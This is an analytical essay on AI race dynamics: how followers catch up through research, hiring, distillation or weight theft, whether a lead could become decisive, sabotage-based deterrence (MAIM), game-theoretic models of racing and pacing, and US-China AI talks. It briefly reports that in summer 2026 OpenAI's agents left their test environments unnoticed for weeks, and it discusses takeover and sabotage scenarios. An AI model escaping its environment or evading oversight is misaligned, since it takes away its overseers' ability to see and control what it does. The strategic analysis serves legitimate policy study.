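A follower can learn from published research, hire the leader's staff, make the same discovery independently, train on the leader's outputs or steal the weights. It needs only one route to work, so the lead can be short even if each route is slow. In Commey's model, each route has a constant chance of success per month and the rates add. Suppose one route would take 12 months on average, another 18 and a third 36. The expected wait is 1 / (1/12 + 1/18 + 1/36), or six months. If the leader completely blocks the 18-month route, the wait rises to nine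 months. The numbers are invented, and real followers combine routes in a single project, but the example shows why one defence rarely adds much time.

Followers can learn an idea as soon as a paper describing it is published, but they still have to work out the missing details by experiment, which takes months and a lot of compute. The leading American companies now publish little about how they train their best models. DeepSeek published much of its method for R1, which helped other followers but also let the leaders use anything they found valuable. Publishing therefore does not necessarily help a follower catch up with the leaders.

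Rivals can also make the same discovery independently. OpenAI hid most of o1's reasoning and did not publish its training recipe, but everyone could see that longer reasoning worked. Knowing that a method works spares a rival many failed attempts. Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came within a point of o1 on Epoch AI's index ten weeks after the full version of o1 came out. Companies that have enough chips and were already doing similar research can reproduce a discovery this way within months, and this is almost impossible to block.

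Researchers who change companies take with them knowledge that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed and how to rescue a long training run. They can't legally take code or data, and a few people may not know how the whole system fits together. Meta's recovery suggests that catching up by hiring takes most of a year. In the summer of 2025, after a disappointing release, Meta hired researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with very large pay offers, and it released Muse Spark in April 2026. Meta already had one of the largest supplies of chips in the world, so another company might have gained less from the same people. Moves between American companies are easy, especially in California, where the law generally voids agreements not to work for a competitor. Visa rules, security concerns and politics make moves between the United States and China harder.

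### Distillation

Distillation copies what a model does without revealing how its developer built it. The follower still needs a good model to start from and its own chips for training. Collecting the stronger model's answers may take only weeks, but it can't begin until the leader gives someone access, so a model the leader keeps to itself can't be copied this way.

In February 2026 OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was still trying to distil OpenAI's models. Later that month Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

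Several leading Chinese laboratories reject the claim that distillation explains their progress. DeepSeek answered an earlier version of the charge in its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1, saying that it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, although the web pages in its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Anthropic itself attributes less than 1% of the exchanges to DeepSeek, which gives DeepSeek's position some support. A few well-chosen exchanges can still teach a model a valuable skill, however, and outsiders cannot check how any of the three used them.

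The American government has since taken the companies' side. On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said that Chinese developers had used "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation to extract capabilities from advanced American models, The Korea Times reported. In Sowetan's *As world debates AI risks, China closes tech gap with US* (2026), Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute said that Chinese developers have an economic advantage because they can learn from advances that American laboratories use enormous amounts of compute to make.

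Distillation may also leave gaps in a model's abilities. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 was so weak at cyberattacks despite its general strength. One plausible reason is that the public versions of American models refuse advanced cyberattack requests, so a developer copying them gets few good answers to train on. But Kimi K3 was more than an imitation. It reached first place on the coding leaderboard run by Arena, where users compare models, and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, called it a genuinely capable model, according to NDTV.

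American companies have made copying harder by hiding more of a model's reasoning. Users see only the answer or a summary, which gives a copier less to train on. Anthropic described stronger defences in October, and Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek is struggling with the change. This suggests that the defences have some effect, but they probably can't stop distillation altogether, because copiers can still train on the answers that companies sell to customers.

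### Stolen weights and laboratory security

Only theft of the model could close the gap in a single day. A thief with enough hardware to run it can use all of its abilities, including those the developer blocks for the public, but does not get the training data, the recipe, the people who built the model or the chips to train its successor.

Model weights can spread quickly. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about two weeks strangers were sharing them on public file-sharing networks. Companies have also lost other secrets to insiders. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI computing systems while he was involved with technology companies in China. The pages described hardware and software rather than a finished model, so a buyer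 would still have needed years of work to use them.

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) is the standard early study of how to protect model weights from theft. It defined five levels of security, from protection against amateurs to protection against the most capable states, and identified 38 ways someone might steal weights. It concluded that defence against the most capable states would require much more investment over the following years. A laboratory could reach the middle levels with measures that well-run companies already knew, such as limiting who can access the weights, but the highest level needed techniques that were not yet ready.

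The companies have improved their security since then, but outsiders cannot tell by how much, because publishing the details would help attackers. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted protections intended to stop criminals and most other non-state attackers from stealing its weights, but it did not claim to be safe from a capable state that singled it out. In the incidents of summer 2026, OpenAI's agents left their test environments and went unnoticed or unreported for weeks. These were not thefts of weights, but they suggest that one of the richest laboratories could not reliably see what was happening inside its own systems.

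Attackers also have better tools than they did in 2024. The jumps in cyber capability that AISI measured in April help defenders find flaws, but they may also help anyone who wants to break into a laboratory. Security that was adequate against a state two years ago may no longer be. A successful theft could also stay secret, because the thief would want to hide it from the victim, who might not want to tell investors even after discovering it. The lack of a well-documented theft of a flagship model from a leading laboratory is therefore only weak evidence that none has happened.

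### Whether copying could put a follower ahead

A copier can reach the leader's level but needs some advantage of its own to get ahead. Suppose a state steals the world's best model, and the developer keeps improving by one index point a month, roughly OpenAI's pace from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. The state has fewer chips and improves by half a point a month. After a year it is six points behind, which is six months of progress at the developer's pace. It would have to steal again to keep up. A state that used distillation instead would start behind, because it would have to wait for the model to go on sale and then train its own.

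The result changes if the leader slows down. If the developer paused for six months while the thief carried on, the thief would finish the pause three points ahead, and the developer might not know it, especially if it did not know about the theft. Even if the leader did not pause, a state with enough chips could pass it, and better algorithms might have the same effect. China currently has too little compute to pass the leader that way. Its developers have made real advances in efficiency, so passing the leader with better algorithms is possible, but American companies can adopt those advances when the Chinese developers publish them.

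Automated research would make theft more valuable, because the thief could use the stolen model to do the research needed to improve it. An unaccountable state with a large supply of chips could then take the lead with a single theft. With current models and China's present share of the world's compute, copying is much more likely to keep such a state a few months behind than to put it ahead.

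## What a leader could do before others respond

A lead of a few months gives lasting power only if the leader can turn its better system into control over its rivals before they catch up, stop the project or find a defence. Suppose a government could use a new system to neutralise a rival's missiles, but would need eighteen months to build the equipment. If the rival can match the system in six months, it will catch up before the equipment is ready. If the government could disable the missiles with a cyberattack that took three weeks to prepare, a six-month lead would be enough unless the rival noticed the preparations.

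A decisive strategic advantage therefore depends on how fast AI improves and how fast its owner can put it to use. People who expect the first project to dominate usually think that AI will at some point improve extremely quickly. Their critics stress how slowly armies, factories and institutions change.

### Bostrom's argument from a fast takeoff

Bostrom calls the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence a takeoff. In *Superintelligence* he called a takeoff fast if it lasted minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasted months or years, and slow if it lasted decades or more. Rival projects in a new technology are often a few months or a few years apart, so if takeoff lasts a week, the first project will almost certainly finish before the second has begun. Several projects will go through a takeoff together if it lasts for decades, and none is likely to get far enough ahead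 to dominate. Bostrom thought a moderate takeoff could lead to either outcome.

A fast takeoff is possible because AI could do the research that improves AI. Each new system would find the next improvement sooner than its predecessor did, as long as the systems' research ability grew faster than the remaining problems got harder.

Speed alone would not be enough to dominate a nuclear power. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if it defeated existing deterrents. A country that can still destroy its rival's cities can refuse to be dominated. To remove that threat, the leader would have to find and destroy the country's submarines and mobile missile launchers, for example, or build a missile defence that let nothing through.

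Such projects take time. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes the sceptics' point that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production. A perfect design for an interceptor missile still needs a factory, tests and trained crews. The paper also cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligent attacker. A threatened country might build decoys or move its launchers more often, which would probably cost it less than the attacker spent on finding the launchers.

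The sceptics are most convincing about weapons that someone has to manufacture. A cyberattack needs no factory because it uses machines the victim already has, and a campaign to deceive or bribe officials needs little more than money and a network connection. A leader in a hurry would probably try these methods first. Nobody knows whether they could disable a nuclear arsenal, and nuclear-armed countries have strong reasons to keep their most important systems off public networks.

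### The same lead at different speeds

Suppose some measure of AI capability doubles every four months. A leader who is four months ahead has twice the follower's capability. Now suppose the leader builds a system that makes AI research ten times faster, and the follower builds its own four months later. In those four months, the leader's capability doubles ten times, growing by a factor of 1,024. The leader is still four months ahead, but is now about a thousand times as capable as the follower by this measure.

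The results for other leads and speeds are these:

| Pace of progress | Two-month lead | Four-month lead | Eight-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present pace | 1.4 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| Three times faster | 2.8 times | 8 times | 64 times |
| Ten times faster | 32 times | 1,024 times | About 1 million times |

These leads span most of the measured gaps, and at the present pace none of them looks decisive. At ten times the pace, even the smallest might be decisive, though a thousandfold gain on a test need not mean a thousandfold gain in military power. The gap would also close if progress hit a limit. If the leader stalled after five doublings, the follower would reach the same point four months after the leader did.

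The response window is counted in calendar time because most of what rivals would do does not speed up with the leader's research. A parliament still needs days to debate, a cargo ship takes weeks to cross the Pacific, and a chip factory takes years to build. Faster research leaves the window the same length but lets the leader achieve more within it. The leader's own factories and armies face the same kinds of delays, so the advantage would appear first in software.

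Released models do not yet show anything like a tenfold acceleration. Epoch AI's capability index rose by about one point a month from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. The best score on the Intelligence Index rose at about the same rate from June to late November 2026, although a change of method makes the second figure less certain. These scores are not the measure used in the example, and companies may have better unreleased models. But if research had become ten times faster during 2026, the public scores would probably have jumped.

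Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of the feedback are arguably visible, because AI agents now do a crucial part of the programming in AI development. Overall progress could still be steady. If programming took half of a project's time and agents made it instantaneous, the project would go only twice as fast. Making the project ten times as fast would require cutting 90% of its time, including most of the waiting for experiments to finish.

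In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, which Rendall and colleagues cite, more than half gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Nobody has seen such a speedup, and the models of late 2026 have not reached that level of ability.

### What rivals could do

Rivals would first have to notice that the leader was close to a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman think they would, because a project of this size leaves traces in electricity use, construction, chip purchases and the movements of researchers. But these traces reveal the size of a project better than its results. Satellite photos can show a data centre but not whether the model inside has just learned to do research by itself. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than aircraft or missiles, so two governments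 could reach opposite conclusions about who was ahead.

Rivals who did notice could try to steal the system. According to Katzke and Futerman, the leader then faces a dilemma. If spies can get in, the rival keeps pace and the lead is worth little, but if they can't, the rival may decide it has to attack. Gathering everything at one secure site makes theft harder but also gives an attacker a single target.

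Sabotage could range from secretly corrupting a training run to openly bombing a data centre. It delays the leader only in proportion to the damage. If the leader is four months ahead and an attack sets it back two months, it is still two months ahead, and its guards are now alert. A rival without good cyberweapons could threaten something else the leader values, such as its trade or its forces abroad.

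Open war between the United States and China over a research project is hard to imagine while both have nuclear weapons and superintelligence is only a theory. Rendall and colleagues think leaders would more likely dismiss the danger as science fiction. They add that this could change if one side's AI were visibly improving itself, since the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Taiwan adds to the risk of war because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it. In a war game that Katzke and Futerman cite, players who were behind in the race regularly ended up in direct military conflict. Real leaders might be more careful, though, because players risk nothing in a game.

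Finally, rivals could bargain. A leader might offer a share of the benefits, or a promise to leave other governments alone, in return for peace while it finished the system. But a leader about to become unstoppable would soon have no need to keep its promises, so rivals would want terms they could enforce, such as on-site inspectors or a copy of the system. They would have the most leverage before the leader finished.

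### Deterrence by sabotage

The best-known proposal for using these responses to keep the peace is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, named after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks (head of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and the technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed it in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Under MAIM, no state would make an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project.

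Under the proposal, rivals would start with covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks, and keep physical strikes on data centres as a last resort. It also includes measures to make the threat less dangerous, such as building data centres far from cities and letting others check that a project is harmless. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, maintains that no superpower would do nothing while a rival turned its lead into a permanent advantage. If sabotage is likely anyway, agreed rules about it are better than none.

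Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) acknowledge in *Against racing to AGI* that MAIM slows both sides down, whereas an ordinary race speeds both up. Their main worry is that MAIM may not last. AI could help each side watch its own project more closely and repair its software, until covert sabotage and cyberattacks no longer worked. The only remaining threat would then be a missile strike on a nuclear-armed country, a situation they consider dangerously unstable.

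Timing is another weakness of deterrence, which needs a trigger that everyone can see, such as a missile launch. A gradual improvement in a model's research ability provides no such trigger. At the tenfold pace in the earlier example, capability doubles every twelve days, so a rival that took six weeks to notice a breakthrough and agree on an attack would face a system about eleven times as capable as it was at the breakthrough. A cautious rival would therefore have to act early, on weak evidence, and might attack a project that was never going to succeed.

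Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) works only if rivals can detect a bid for AI dominance in time, damage it badly enough and avoid starting a war. It is more plausible against slow projects in a few very large data centres than against a sudden advance in algorithms. American companies and the Chinese state can already attack each other's networks to some extent, so a mild form of mutual sabotage is realistic. There is much less reason to believe that sabotage could reliably stop a determined government.

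### Whether racing defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions of people who want the United States to race, and argue that those assumptions are reasons not to. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care most about their own survival. If so, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack the project. A system that could defeat every army would also be extremely dangerous if its makers lost control of it. If they kept control, the few people in charge could overrule Congress and the courts as easily as they could a foreign government.

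Katzke and Futerman argue that an American project could avoid a serious risk of war in three circumstances. China might not understand what was at stake, but then China would not be racing, and the United States would have less reason to race. The project might stay secret, but that is unlikely for one so large. Or China might think it could still win, but that would mean the race was very close and left no time to spare for safety.

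They conclude that the two countries are in a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does. In their example, each side gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The printed table gives this result only if each cell lists the column player first.) If the other side holds back with probability *p*, holding back earns an expected 10*p* points and racing earns 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. Holding back is better if *p* is above 1/9, so each side needs to be only about 11% confident that the other will hold back.

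The conclusion depends heavily on the value of winning alone. If it were 9 points instead of 2, each side would need to be more than 50% confident that the other would hold back before doing so itself. If it were 12, racing would always be the better choice, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. A government that is sure it can control superintelligence and survive the reaction will put the value near the top of that range, so an argument that assumes a value of 2 will not persuade it.

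Katzke and Futerman use an example to show how restraint can fail even when everyone sees the danger. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 10% chance it would lose control of a superintelligence it built, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If it considers both outcomes equally disastrous, it will build. An agreement that lowered the estimated chance of China building one from 20% to 5% would reverse the decision, even without perfect inspections.

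Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about inspections because they expect a superintelligence project to look different from ordinary commercial AI. But OpenAI already splits its compute between research and customers. Katzke and Futerman also concede that such a project would be harder to identify if it used more efficient algorithms or distributed training, which some companies reportedly use now.

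It is also uncertain whether both countries are racing. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, and cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attributes the story of a Chinese race mainly to American companies and officials. They also note that the US government would hardly have allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China if it were set on winning. If they are right, the danger of a preventive attack is lower for now, but loud American talk of winning could persuade Beijing to start racing.

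### A model of preemption

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker conclusion with a model of two states that are already racing. Each must decide whether to deploy a powerful system now or let the other do so. Let *V* be the value of the system if it works safely, *π* the probability that it does, *D* the loss that each side suffers if it causes a catastrophe, *I* the leader's cost, and *S* the follower's share of the prize. The expected payoffs are:

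- Leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- Follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever *V* is greater than *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*π*), however large *D* is. But deployment has a positive expected value for the leader only if *V* is greater than (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / ((1 − *S*)*π*). Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", where each state deploys even though it expects a net loss.

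Suppose the system costs 10 to deploy and has an 80% chance of being safe. If it is safe, the leader gets a prize worth 30 and the follower gets nothing. If it is unsafe, it causes a catastrophe and each side loses 200. The leader can expect 24 − 40 − 10 = −26 and the follower −40, so both states would rather lead. They prefer to lead whenever the prize is worth more than 12.5, but the leader breaks even only at 62.5. If the catastrophe were ten times as bad, the break-even value would rise to 512.5, and the states would still race at any value above 12.5.

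A state that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has an even stronger reason to hurry. If it thinks its system is 80% likely to be safe and the rival's only 70%, deploying first lowers the chance of losing 200 by 10 percentage points, which is worth 20. That exceeds the cost of 10, so the state would deploy even if the system had no other value. Tan therefore doubts that a limited disaster would stop the race, because it would make each side more afraid of the other's system as well as its own.

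The model assumes that if one state holds back, the other will deploy an equally risky system. If neither deployed, both would get 0, which is much better than −26. Tan leaves this option out because the model assumes the race is already under way. Tan contrasts it with a RAND study of the choice before a race, in which restraint can be stable if the danger outweighs the advantage of being first. Katzke and Futerman likewise describe governments that can still choose not to start. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether the United States and China still have that choice, and the weak evidence that China is racing suggests that they may.

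Tan also assumes that the winner takes nearly everything. If the follower could expect half the prize, neither side would gain by going first. In the example, guaranteeing the follower about 44% of the prize would delay deployment until the value reached 112.5, the point at which the two states together would break even. A follower that can catch up within months, before the leader has seized control, already has something like this guarantee. The pressure to deploy first and the decisive advantage therefore both depend on the doubtful assumption that the follower cannot catch up in time.

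In the model, the leader can wait as long as inspections show that its rival is far from finishing. Once they show that the rival is close, the leader may rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing. Tan would therefore combine inspections with a binding promise to share the prize.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States had a much longer lead in nuclear weapons than any AI developer has today. It tested its first bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union followed in August 1949. While the United States was the only nuclear power, it failed to stop the Soviet Union from tightening its hold on Eastern Europe or blockading West Berlin. American planes broke the blockade by flying in food and coal.

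The atomic bomb did not give the United States control of the Soviet Union quickly enough. The United States had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and around fifty in mid-1948, with few aircraft able to carry them. In May 1949 an American military committee concluded that a planned atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. The Soviet army could meanwhile have overrun much of Western Europe. Americans had also just fought a world war, and their leaders did not want to start another to prevent a danger that was still some years away.

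Washington also misjudged how long it had. In 1949 the CIA thought the first Soviet bomb would most probably come in mid-1953. But Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project had shortened the work, and the explosions over Japan had shown that a bomb was possible. The United States did try to bargain with the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put atomic energy under international control, but Moscow objected to inspections and to the United States keeping its bombs until the system was in place.

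The American nuclear monopoly is evidence against the idea that a large lead automatically becomes dominance, but it is only one case, and it differs from AI. A bomb could not help design or build the next one, whereas a capable AI system might help do both and could run on every suitable chip its owner controlled. A less restrained government might also have used the monopoly more aggressively. On the other hand, China could retaliate with nuclear weapons today, which the Soviet Union could not do in 1946. A leader in AI would therefore have to do something harder than what the United States failed to do, and probably in months instead of four years.

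### Whether AI has a finish line

The blogger Scott Alexander objects to the idea of a race. He argues in *Most Technologies Aren't Races* that nobody won the race for electricity or cars in a way that mattered for long. Thomas Edison, Karl Benz and Henry Ford got rich, but every developed country now has electricity and cars, and the balance of power hardly changed. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or didn't. Alexander thinks AI is more like the stealth bomber, where a country two years behind still has aircraft, though slightly worse ones.

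He makes an exception for a fast takeoff, in which a system crosses a threshold and then improves itself too quickly for a rival six months behind to respond. He doubts that this will happen while compute limits progress, and adds that anyone who expects it should worry more about controlling the system than about China. The claim that AI is just another technology is inconsistent with the claim that losing the race would be a catastrophe.

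A long enough lead in a technology can give one country power over another, even if there is no point at which the race is won. Britain industrialised decades before China, and its steamships and guns helped it win the Opium War of 1839–42. But Britain did not rule the world, partly because Germany and the United States industrialised soon afterwards. By this comparison, if AI spreads like earlier technologies, it might give the leading countries power over those far behind, but a six-month lead would not be enough to dominate a close rival.

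AI would be an exception if its own research made it improve much faster, if the leader could use the result without first building new factories or armies, and if the leader could then stop others from following. An AI leader might be able to sabotage every other project, whereas Edison could not use electricity to stop his competitors from generating their own. None of the public AI systems of 2026 is close to meeting all three conditions, although their skill at cyberattacks is a step towards the last two.

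### The talks between the United States and China

In September 2026, the two governments began to prepare for a smaller danger. After Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington, the governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

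The White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to disclose, as InfoCom noted in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo suggests that an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country would be a likely trigger. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents, and the United States is still building its reporting system. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other.

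Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out the American aims on 10 November, a week before Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Shenzhen. He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead.

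A working channel could matter most where the two countries are already suspicious of each other. If an American test agent accidentally shut down a Chinese hospital, Beijing might think it was an attack, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. The channel would be less useful after deliberate sabotage, since the government responsible would have a strong reason to deny it. The agreement neither limits what either side may build nor lets inspectors into data centres, so it does little to assure China that an American project will stop short of a decisive advantage. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that these limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

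## How rivalry and shared designs affect safety

When a follower thinks it can still catch up, both it and the leader have a reason to hurry. To save time, both may skip tests or use a system before they know how to control it. Since 2013, researchers have built several mathematical models of this trade-off between speed and safety. In most of them, a larger reward for winning makes a disaster more likely. Their results conflict on whether rivals should know each other's progress and whether shared designs would make the race safer.

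### A race in which teams trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among *n* teams. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the first AI. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, so the probability of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level.

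A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a working AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival builds a working AI, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. A team does not mind who wins if *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1. Giving up all safety adds only 1 to a team's score, so skill usually decides the race when μ is large, and corner-cutting matters more when μ is small.

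The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. The result depends on what the teams know.

Suppose first that no team knows any capability, including its own. Armstrong and his co-authors thought this was close to the truth in 2013, because laboratories knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more to the team than a win by an equally careful rival. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and those wins are now riskier by ε. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/μ = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = μ/(*en*).

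If each team knows only its own capability *x*, the same reasoning gives *s* = *x* / (1 + *e*(*n* − 1)). Stronger teams take more care because they are likely to win anyway.

If everyone knows every team's capability, only the gap Δ between the best two teams matters. The second team can overtake a leader with safety *s* by lowering its own safety to just under *s* − Δ. Its expected payoff is then just under *s* − Δ, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* if it lets the leader win. Overtaking is worthwhile only if *s* is above Δ/*e*, so the leader sets its safety at Δ/*e*. In all three formulas, safety is capped at 1.

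Take two teams with μ = 2 and *e* = 1, where A has a capability of 1.5 and B has 1.1:

| What the teams know | A's safety | B's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| Their own capability | 0.75 | 0.55 | 25% |
| Both capabilities | 0.4 | 0 | 60% |

In this model's equilibrium, the most capable team always wins and is never less careful than its rivals. Rivalry reduces safety by making that team take fewer precautions.

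If A refuses to cut safety to stay ahead, B can win by being less careful. B overtakes A whenever its safety level is further below A's than its capability is. Suppose everyone knows the teams' capabilities and A insists on a safety level of 0.9. B can then win with a safety level just under 0.5, and the chance of disaster is about 50%. That is lower than the 60% when A cuts corners to stay ahead, so A's restraint helps everyone except A. But this depends on B understanding the danger. If B wrongly believes that its system is safe without any precautions, it will take none, and its victory will end in disaster.

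Averaged over all the capabilities that the teams might have, the chances of disaster are:

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, μ = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, μ = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, μ = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, μ = 2, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Disaster is more likely when teams' capabilities are closer together, when enmity is higher and, usually, when there are more teams. Adding teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. For example, with μ = 5 and enmity *e* = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and about 1% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

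### Whether rivals should know each other's progress

The most surprising result is that knowing about rivals' progress can make a race more dangerous. A team that learns a rival is close behind has a strong reason to cut corners, whereas without that information it would have to prepare for an average race. This seems to favor secrecy, though Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy also makes it harder to build trust.

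Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, found that the argument depends on the original model's extreme assumption that the team with the highest score wins even if its lead is tiny. They modelled a race between two teams in which luck also matters. If one team's score is *d* higher than the other's, its chance of winning is 1 / (1 + exp(−*md*)), where *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. With a lead of 0.2, a team wins about 60% of the time if *m* is 2, 77% if it is 6 and 98% if it is 20. The original model is the limit in which *m* is infinite.

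In the main simulation, with μ = 1.44 and *e* = 0.9, it was more dangerous for teams to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own when *m* was above about 6, and safer when *m* was below that. Teams that learn they are far apart compete less hard, because the weaker one has little chance of catching up and so the stronger one has little to fear. Teams that learn they are close still cut corners, but this gains them less when luck matters. A team that knows only its own capability never learns that the race is effectively over, so it keeps taking risks. It was still at least as safe for teams to know no one's capability, including their own, as in either of the other cases. The exact threshold comes from one simulation in a preliminary draft, so it matters less than the reason behind it.

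Small leads have mattered little so far because the top American companies keep overtaking one another. By this reasoning, it is probably safer at present for companies to know where their rivals stand. That could change if automated research turned a lead of a few weeks into a permanent one. Emery and colleagues also expect a more decisive race if progress comes mainly from adding computing power to known methods, since everyone could then see who had the most.

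They also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's system is dangerous too, each team relies partly on the other's precautions and takes fewer of its own. With maximum enmity, equal weight on the two teams' safety and no knowledge of capabilities, each team takes half as much care as when only the winner can cause a disaster, unless it was already taking the maximum care. Losers also tend to be the weaker teams, which take fewer precautions. This version seems closer to the present, when several companies run similar systems at the same time.

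### When rivals can slow down together

In these models, each team chooses only once. Real companies can watch one another and change course, which may make restraint easier. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. The leaders of other American AI companies soon supported the idea.

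In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two companies that care only about profit would do this without being forced. Each company can change its speed at any time, from a complete pause to a maximum. Safety knowledge advances at a steady fraction *g* of that maximum. There is no danger as long as the more advanced company stays within what safety knowledge can handle. If it goes further, both companies risk a disaster that would end all their profits. A company's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β.

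In the simplest version, the risk beyond the line is a constant λ per year. If both companies start level on the line, the outcome depends on two cutoffs:

- If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), they cannot keep up a permanent agreement to stay on the line.
- If λ is between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, both racing and pacing are stable.
- If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is stable and all-out racing is not.

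Suppose a company's own progress at full speed raises its profits by 20% a year, its rival's progress at full speed lowers them by 10%, and safety advances at half the maximum speed. If both companies race, their profits grow by about 10% a year, compared with 5% if both go only as fast as safety advances. When the risk from racing is below 5% a year, racing is worth it for both companies. Between 5% and 10%, both would prefer to slow down together, but neither wants to slow down while the other races, because doing so alone lowers its profit growth by 10 percentage points. Above 10%, a company would gain by pausing for a while even if its rival never slowed.

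Faster safety research makes restraint easier. If safety advanced at 80% of the maximum speed instead of 50%, the cutoffs would fall from 5% and 10% to 2% and 4%. At a risk of 3% a year, pacing would become possible.

Secrecy makes restraint harder because a company can build a lead before its rival notices. In the same example, with a discount rate of 30% a year, a risk of 5.5% a year supports pacing only if hidden progress is discovered within about five months. At a risk of 7.5%, discovery can take more than two and a half years. The acceptable delay depends heavily on how dangerous the companies think the technology is, and they may disagree about that.

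The companies in this model consider only their own lost profits. They would slow down more readily if they also cared about harm to everyone else. If capabilities start out far beyond what safety knowledge can handle, the leader may prefer to keep racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long and leave it exposed to the danger in the meantime.

Trust can matter as much as information. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce it. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier model by Fudenberg and Koh, treats this as a coordination problem. It assumes that stopping is permanent, that the danger comes only from further development, and that each company worries its rival may be one that will never stop. If trust is low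 enough, both companies race until disaster strikes. If trust is intermediate, they may either stop at once or race to the end.

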